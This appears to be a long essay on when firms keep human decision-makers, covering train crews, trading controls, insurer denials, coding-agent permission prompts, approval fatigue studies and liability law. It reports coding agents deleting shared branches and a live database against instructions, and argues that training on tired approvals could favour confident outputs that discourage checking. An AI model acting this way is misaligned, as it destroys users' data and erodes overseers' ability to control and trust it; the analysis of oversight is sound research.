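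The two sides also disagreed about how much the rule would cost. The railroads told the court that their labor costs would surge, as Chiem (2024) reported in *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*. The agency estimated the total cost at $6.6 million over ten years, most of it for applying for exceptions and complying with their conditions. It counted no labor costs for the largest railroads because they already employed two people per train. The railroads replied that the main cost was the future wages the rule would stop them from saving, so they presumably hoped to run trains with smaller crews. The majority called this cost speculative because a railroad could still apply to use one person, but Branch thought the agency should have counted it.

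The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule that the Biden administration had written. Republican administrations are rarely eager to defend labor-friendly regulation, so the unions' political influence may have mattered as much as the evidence.

### Automatic limits on share trading

In stock trading, software replaced many human decision-makers. According to MIT Technology Review, Goldman Sachs employed about 600 people to trade shares at its New York headquarters in 2000 and two by 2017, with computer engineers supporting the trading software. Traders had no powerful union to object, and their employers were competing on speeds measured in milliseconds.

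On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes how an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. The two federal market regulators traced the sequence in a joint report that September.

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to share prices, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its software sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the firm's software sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes.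 An earlier sale of that size, which the firm made partly by hand and partly with software that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

The futures exchange's software ended the worst of the fall by pausing trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares. Defense One recommends "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons by analogy. The analogy is loose because stock market circuit breakers are automatic, and a person would often have halted trading too late.

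In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that connect directly to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders to exchanges without any check. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. People set and review the limits, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year, but nobody has to approve individual orders.

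Less than two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a faulty software installation. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. On August 1, 2012, a signal meant for the new software switched on a disused function on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

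People at Knight had several chances to stop this. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Another tool displayed Knight's growing positions, but it relied on someone noticing them and could not block orders. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

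Knight paid for almost all of this itself. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC fined it $12 million, a small sum beside the trading loss. Knight therefore had about as strong a financial reason to control its software as a firm can have, and still controlled it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the market then removed a careless firm, as it did with Uber's self-driving unit. But the episode gave other brokers reason to set limits that worked without anyone reading an email, and no reason to have people approve orders.

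### Doctors who sign insurance denials

In health insurance, a doctor can remain part of a decision without doing much. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims when the diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of conditions for the test or treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records the reporters obtained.

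At that rate, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The reporters also quoted a former Cigna doctor who said he and his colleagues could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right codes, that it does not use AI, and that it cannot stop anyone from getting care because the review happens after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied can still be billed. Patients sued the company in California that July.

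UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's estimate. Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota that November. They alleged that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for patients who still needed care, and that it knew the program had an error rate of 90 percent.

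UnitedHealth denies this. It says nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

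The 90 percent figure is the families' estimate of how often patients won when they appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from it how often the program was wrong about everyone else.

Even so, appeals affect the insurer's incentives. These patients had Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally gains when it pays for less care. Across all such plans, the research organization KFF found that patients appealed about one in ten refusals of advance approval in 2022, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. If patients appealed wrongful refusals and won at those rates, an insurer that wrongly refused a $4,000 stay would pay about $320 on average and keep the other $3,680. Patients with good cases probably appeal more often than that, and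 the insurer also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Still, this insurer profits from many of its mistakes, whereas the claims office in the earlier example lost a little from each one. A reviewer who catches wrongful refusals costs the insurer a salary plus the claims it then has to pay.

California responded with a law, sponsored by the state's medical association, that took effect in January 2025. It bars AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may do so, after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Insurers may still let software approve claims, which makes sense because they have little reason to approve too many.

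California's law wouldn't have protected the patients in the UnitedHealth case even if they had lived in the state, because federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a qualified professional review a refusal before they issue it. The California law also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. Cigna's doctors were licensed too, so the law's effect depends largely on whether inspectors can prove that a doctor who signed a refusal never really considered it. A 2025 Arizona law tries to address this by requiring the reviewing doctor to use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

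### Losses, unions and regulators

| | What firms saved | Who paid for mistakes | Who resisted | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airliner cockpits** | A third salary on each flight | Passengers, crews and the airline | Unions | Two pilots on large airliners |
| **Freight trains** | A conductor's pay | Crews, nearby towns and the railroad | Unions, firefighters and local officials | Two people, with exceptions |
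| **Share trading** | Traders' pay and lost time | Mostly the broker, sometimes other investors | Almost nobody | Automatic limits on orders |
| **Health insurance** | Doctors' time and the cost of care | Patients | Patients and doctors' associations | A clinician must decide to refuse care |

In these industries firms generally tried to remove people, or reduce the time they spent, when it would save money. Having to bear large losses themselves gave airlines and brokers a reason to want reliable systems, but it did not make firms keep any particular person involved. The mining company Rio Tinto, for example, has run iron-ore trains in Western Australia with nobody aboard since about 2018, although it owns the mines, track and trains and would bear much of the cost of a derailment. Staff in Perth, many hundreds of miles away, watch the trains. Few people live near the line, and driverless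 trains don't have to stop to change drivers.

Unions kept people in place more effectively, but not forever. United's third crew member on the Boeing 737 lasted until 1981, and navigators are gone. Train conductors have survived partly because their unions eventually won a federal rule as well as a contract. Workers' influence is therefore hard to separate from that of regulators, who often act at workers' request. The 737 is the best evidence that unions matter on their own, because the federal rule was the same for every airline.

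Regulators protected human decision-makers more reliably than anything else did, but not in every case. They required automatic limits in trading, where waiting for a person would have made much of the business impossible, but required a clinician for insurance refusals, which can usually wait until someone has read the file. Armies similarly let machines respond to incoming missiles and kept people to decide on targets that could wait.

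The disputes over flight engineers and conductors were also less about human control than they first appear, because nobody involved proposed removing the last person aboard. Airlines removed the flight engineers, who assisted the pilots, and left the pilots in command, much as the Army removed its targeting staff and kept the commander.

None of these firms clearly paid to keep human decision-makers simply because its managers valued human judgment in itself. That may partly be because such cases are less likely to become known. If an insurer pays doctors to read every file, patients have little reason to sue and reporters have little reason to write about it.

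## What happens to human approval of AI agents

A programmer who works with an AI agent can switch off its requests for approval altogether, whereas Cigna's doctors still had to sign each refusal, even if they spent about a second on it. Coding agents provide the best evidence of how long human approval lasts, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale and the companies that supply the agents can count every request.

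### One session with a coding agent

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this setting purposefully conservative.

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug and then "clean up old branches", which are parallel copies of the code that let programmers work on different changes at once. The agent asks to edit a file, and the developer reads the change and approves it. It then asks to run the tests, edit a second file and run the tests again. After a dozen requests, he has stopped reading them. He turns on the setting that accepts everything and goes to lunch. He meant the branches on his own laptop, but the agent lists those on the company's shared server and deletes the ones whose names look old.

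The lunch is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar deletion from the company's log of incidents.

Reading an approval request may not protect a user, because such requests usually show a command but not its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. Some cases involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

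### How many requests people accept

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure had risen to 97 percent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high rate of approval doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive person would approve 97. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy, and has little reason to reject a request to run the tests.

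In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of those who had wrote at least one rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

As people gain experience with AI agents, they more often let them act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw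 the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience. It covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. People also interrupted the agent mainly for reasons other than danger. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

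Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built, and used Claude to classify them. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

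Other companies' products offer similar ways to avoid approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot can approve actions automatically inside a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the harm an agent can do outside it. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's requests by 84 percent. Copilot and Cursor, another coding tool, also have modes that skip approval entirely.

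### Whether people notice a dangerous request

Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic directly tested people's attention. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, would have blocked the same commands.

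| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the software caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from approving many actions that are almost all harmless. According to the table, the testers and the software together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the software alone.

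Anthropic sells the software that performed best in this comparison. The testers also were not risking their own code, so developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than the testers' 13.6 percent, though they may tire just as quickly. In an earlier test on 52 risky actions from real sessions, Anthropic found that the software missed 17 percent. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

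People did better in a shorter experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 40 percent of the overreaching actions (96 of 238). When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46 percent got through, a small difference given how few people took part.

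Yan asked a third group to write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group let through about 60 percent of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Narayanan and Kapoor's preset limits would have the same weakness if the people who set them put off the hard decisions.

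In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running privileged commands or connecting to outside services. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said the same. Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking the actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

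Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but the results give little reason to think that more warnings would solve the problem.

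In the survey, how much freedom developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2 percent. Armies, in contrast, usually decided which weapons could fire automatically based on the kind of threat. If a firm leaves the choice to each employee's settings, one employee may check an agent's actions carefully while another lets it act without approval.

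For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that the practitioners' scrutiny depended partly on trust and time pressure. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

### Loss of skill

A tired reviewer can recover after a break, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that longer use of AI also erodes the skills reviewers need.

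The idea of a human in the loop has been traced to three traditions. Aviation contributed the operator who prevents accidents, autonomous-weapons policy the person who authorizes consequential actions, and machine learning the person whose responses are used to train systems. An agent's user may now do all three jobs while trying to finish his own work. The weapons tradition suits agents badly in one respect, because an officer who approves a strike knows that the decision is consequential, whereas a developer gets the same kind of request for a test run as for a deletion.

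Their argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Hawley saw the same problem in Patriot crews, who lost practice as the machine did more. A developer who no longer writes code may likewise get worse at spotting mistakes in it, while the agent produces plans and actions faster than the developer can read them.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training will favor confident summaries that discourage checking, which makes the next round of approvals even less careful.

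Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They could plausibly lose skills as a result, but the evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite an MIT experiment in which Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided. But the weaker connectivity may reflect an easier task rather than a loss of skill, and the experiment didn't test people overseeing agents.

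The evidence from medicine is stronger. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients, but the drop is what one would expect if the doctors had come to depend on the software.

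Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. Agents are also changing too fast for people to adjust. The data on interruptions give the objection some support, however, since experienced users did seem to find another way to supervise.
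- *Better explanations and records will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong or inspire too much trust, and that reading them takes the same attention that users are losing.
- *Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that companies which train AI on the approvals of inattentive people are training it on a poor guide to what people want.

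Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They would also have users record their own view before seeing the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures like this on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on AI, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. In the earlier inequality, these remedies raise r, the share of errors the reviewer catches, but also w, the cost of the review. A firm would have to pay for them when it could instead use software, which doesn't get tired.

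### How longer tasks change the price of review

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

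A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works alone. METR (2026) noted in January that AI usually finishes tasks much faster than people do. Suppose an agent finishes a 27-hour task in two hours, and a person can check the work in a tenth of the time it would take to do it. Checking then takes 2.7 hours, which is a small share of the labor saved but longer than the agent took, so people become the slowest part of the process.

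Approving every action an AI agent takes requires more staff time, because somebody has to stay nearby throughout a two-hour session. An agent that stops for permission at midnight may do nothing until morning. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or a developer runs several at once.

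But longer tasks also make it more valuable to check the result. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so a firm that didn't check such work would accept many failures. Longer time horizons therefore weaken the case for approving each step much more than the case for reviewing the finished work.

The pressure may also be building more slowly than METR's figures suggest. Those figures are imprecise, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Ordinary use was also brief. In early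 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

### What firms removed and what they kept

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, while large companies could still choose. When the software blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

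Anthropic's customers had different reasons for adopting auto mode. Gusto found that tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely, so auto mode replaced a review that had largely stopped working. It now blocks something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Nuro wanted agents to work overnight and have finished code ready for engineers to review by morning. Adobe's engineers also review finished changes to its web pages. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, so they don't show how often switching to auto mode goes badly.

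At Adobe and Nuro, people stopped approving each action but still reviewed the result. This saved time, but none of these accounts mentions dismissing an approver, since the developers who clicked "approve" had other work to do. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, but the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

Human review might be dropped to save money or because it no longer catches errors, and a simple calculation helps to separate the two reasons. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a developer spends ten seconds, worth 25 cents, reading each request. Suppose also that developers catch 17 percent of dangerous requests when fresh and 5 percent when tired, as Anthropic's testers did.

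| Loss from one dangerous action | Saved per request, fresh reviewer | Saved per request, tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 8.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| $20,000 | 34 cents | 10 cents |
| $1 million | $17 | $5 |

With $5,000 at stake, a firm that drops the review does so to save money, because even a fresh reviewer costs more than he saves. With $20,000 at stake, the firm drops the review because the reviewer is tired, and it could instead send him fewer requests or give him breaks. With $1 million at stake, even a tired reviewer is worth keeping if nothing else would catch the error, which fits Anthropic's advice about live systems.

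Customer service is a clearer case of saving wages. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. But these employees answered customers and didn't approve an agent's actions, so Klarna's reversal is only indirect evidence about approvers.

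A firm can also respond to a failure by limiting what the agent can do. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and promising a mode in which the agent could only plan. These measures don't depend on anyone reading an approval request carefully.

A firm might even keep an approver who catches almost nothing, so that there is someone to blame when an agent causes harm. In The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines*, the AI governance adviser Kay Firth-Butterfield recalls the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. A developer who approved fifty requests in one morning would be easy to blame if one of them proved disastrous.

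## Whether law can give firms a commander's reasons

A developer who takes the blame for an agent's mistake is probably one of the least powerful people in the company. Armed forces, at least in principle, also hold the commander responsible. A captain can lose her command over a mistake made while she was asleep, and a general can go to prison for crimes he never ordered. If executives faced similar consequences for their software, they might have a commander's reasons to supervise it.

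Lawmakers can try to give companies those reasons by making them pay for more of the harm their software does, leaving each company to decide whether a human reviewer is worth the expense. They can instead require a reviewer.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for failing to control his troops. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets out what prosecutors must prove against a military commander:

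- Forces under his effective control committed war crimes or other crimes covered by the treaty, as a result of his failure to control them properly.
- He knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- He did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for prosecution.

The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If an autonomous drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the drone has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander himself acted criminally, for instance by launching a weapon he knew couldn't tell the two apart.

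Even when soldiers plainly commit crimes, courts seldom convict their commanders this way. An American court martial acquitted Captain Ernest Medina in 1971, although his company had murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did convict several commanders. The International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, in March 2016 for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic, but its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018. *All Necessary and Reasonable Measures* explains that the appeal judges held that the trial court had been wrong to find that he did too little to prevent and punish the crimes.

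The appeal judges thought the trial court had overlooked how hard it was for Bemba to control troops in another country. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* objects that their reasoning about a "remote commander" left several issues unresolved. An expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the ruling weakened the basis of the command responsibility doctrine. The idea that distance is an excuse might appeal to an executive whose software operates in forty countries.

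Officers have more reason to fear for their careers than to fear prison. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that US Navy Regulations hold a captain responsible for her ship even when she is off the bridge. If the ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep, the Navy relieves her of command. Filler argues that the same rule applies to AI, so a commander who delegates a task to a machine still answers for how the machine performs it.

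The captain of the USS Fitzgerald was in his cabin when the destroyer hit a merchant ship in 2017. The Navy removed him from command, and later removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet. It also brought criminal charges against the captain, but dropped them in 2019. Removing an officer from command is much easier than convicting him, because his superiors only need to have lost confidence in him.

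A company's board can dismiss a chief executive just as easily, but it acts for the shareholders, who may have gained from a decision that hurt others. If cutting reviewers raises profits but harms customers, the board might reward the executive.

### Who pays for a company's mistakes

Suppose a company's software causes $10 million of harm to strangers, and a court orders the company to pay the full amount. Its insurer might cover $6 million and the software's supplier $1 million. Thousands of shareholders would share the remaining $3 million loss, each losing a little. The executive who removed the human reviewer may lose part of a bonus. If the company has only $1 million in assets and no insurance, the victims won't recover most of their losses, because shareholders don't usually have to pay a company's debts.

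Insurance can remove a company's reason to be careful, but an insurer that charges less when the company employs good reviewers gives the company a reason to keep them. To do this, the insurer has to know whether the reviewers catch errors, which is hard to observe from outside.

American law has occasionally come close to command responsibility for executives. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to his subordinates. The court held that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation of the food law could be guilty without taking part in it, unless he had been powerless to act. In one respect this was stricter than command responsibility, since prosecutors didn't have to prove that he knew or should have known about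 the violation. But Park was fined $250, and American law has no general equivalent of this rule for AI.

Courts are more likely to order the company to pay, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused him the discount. The airline argued that it couldn't be held liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.

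The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and most people would not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If a hundred passengers each lost $650 this way and five won their cases, the airline would compensate for only 5 percent of the harm. The tribunal also didn't require Air Canada to have a person answer customers' questions. The airline was liable for the chatbot's error much as it would have been for an employee's, so the ruling gives companies a reason to provide accurate answers but no particular reason to have people provide them.

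People harmed by software often can't prove what went wrong, so the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the AI had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. This could have helped a job applicant who suspected that unfair software had rejected her. But governments seemed unlikely to agree on the directive, and one European Parliament committee considered it "premature and unnecessary", according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

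A separate EU directive on defective products, which treats software as a product, is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It mainly covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for the rejected applicant. It also places liability primarily on the manufacturer rather than on the company that decided to use the software.

Some insurers no longer want to pay for AI's mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to do so at the time. But in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover, through Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that performs worse than expected.

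An insurance exclusion increases the share of a loss that a large company bears, because the company has to pay from its own funds. It has much less effect on a small company that couldn't pay anyway, and that company's victims may be worse off because no insurer will compensate them.

### The claims office with a larger share of the loss

The claims office in the earlier example dropped a $5 review that would have caught half of its software's mistakes, because it bore only 20 percent of each $2,000 loss. The table varies that share. In the last column, the software is also better and makes a tenth as many mistakes.

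| Share of loss the office bears | Review saves the office, 1% error rate | Review saves the office, 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 per claim | $0.20 per claim |
| 50% | $5 per claim | $0.50 per claim |
| 75% | $7.50 per claim | $0.75 per claim |
| 100% | $10 per claim | $1 per claim |

With the original software, liability could give this office the same reason as the air force to keep a reviewer, without changing anybody's values, if the office had to pay more than half of customers' losses from wrongful refusals. If customers recovered their full losses in three-quarters of those cases, the office would gain $2.50 per claim by keeping the reviewer.

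Liability for the customer's loss no longer makes review profitable once the error rate falls to 0.1 percent. Even if the office bears the entire loss, review costs $5 and saves it only $1. The true saving is probably smaller, because a bored reviewer would catch less than half the mistakes. A court would have to award more than five times the customer's loss to make review profitable again. Otherwise, the office will keep the reviewer only if the law directly requires it.

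At that error rate, however, the law would make the office spend $5 to prevent $1 of harm. Supporters would need a reason other than preventing average losses. They might think that anyone an insurer refuses is entitled to have a person listen to her, even if the software is nearly always right. The law would then supply v, the inequality's term for the value of human control itself, to an office that placed no value on such control.

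A bare requirement would also tempt the office to comply as cheaply as possible. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, five minutes of review costs $5. A reviewer who signs in 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna, costs two cents per signature and catches almost nothing.

### The EU's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to requiring human decisions for their own sake. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the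 result.

A bank could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a similar problem involving two companies. The German credit agency SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

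The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application if the score was poor. The CJEU held that if lenders draw strongly on a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided the rule by calling its score mere preparation, and applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

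Under the judgment, a process can count as automated even if a person makes the final decision. This could give lenders a reason to let employees depart from the scores, since a score that employees often overruled would be harder to describe as decisive. But the court didn't specify how often employees would have to disagree with the scores or how long they should spend on a file.

The exceptions leave companies considerable room to automate decisions. A lender that does so under the contract exception has to provide a person when an applicant asks for one, but many applicants won't ask. This right gives applicants a form of appeal without requiring a person to take part in every decision.

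Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but Parliament still had to agree its own. Until the institutions agree on a change, the existing article applies.

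### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or lend to, and concerns how companies design them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risks, the people assigned to this work must be able to

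- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

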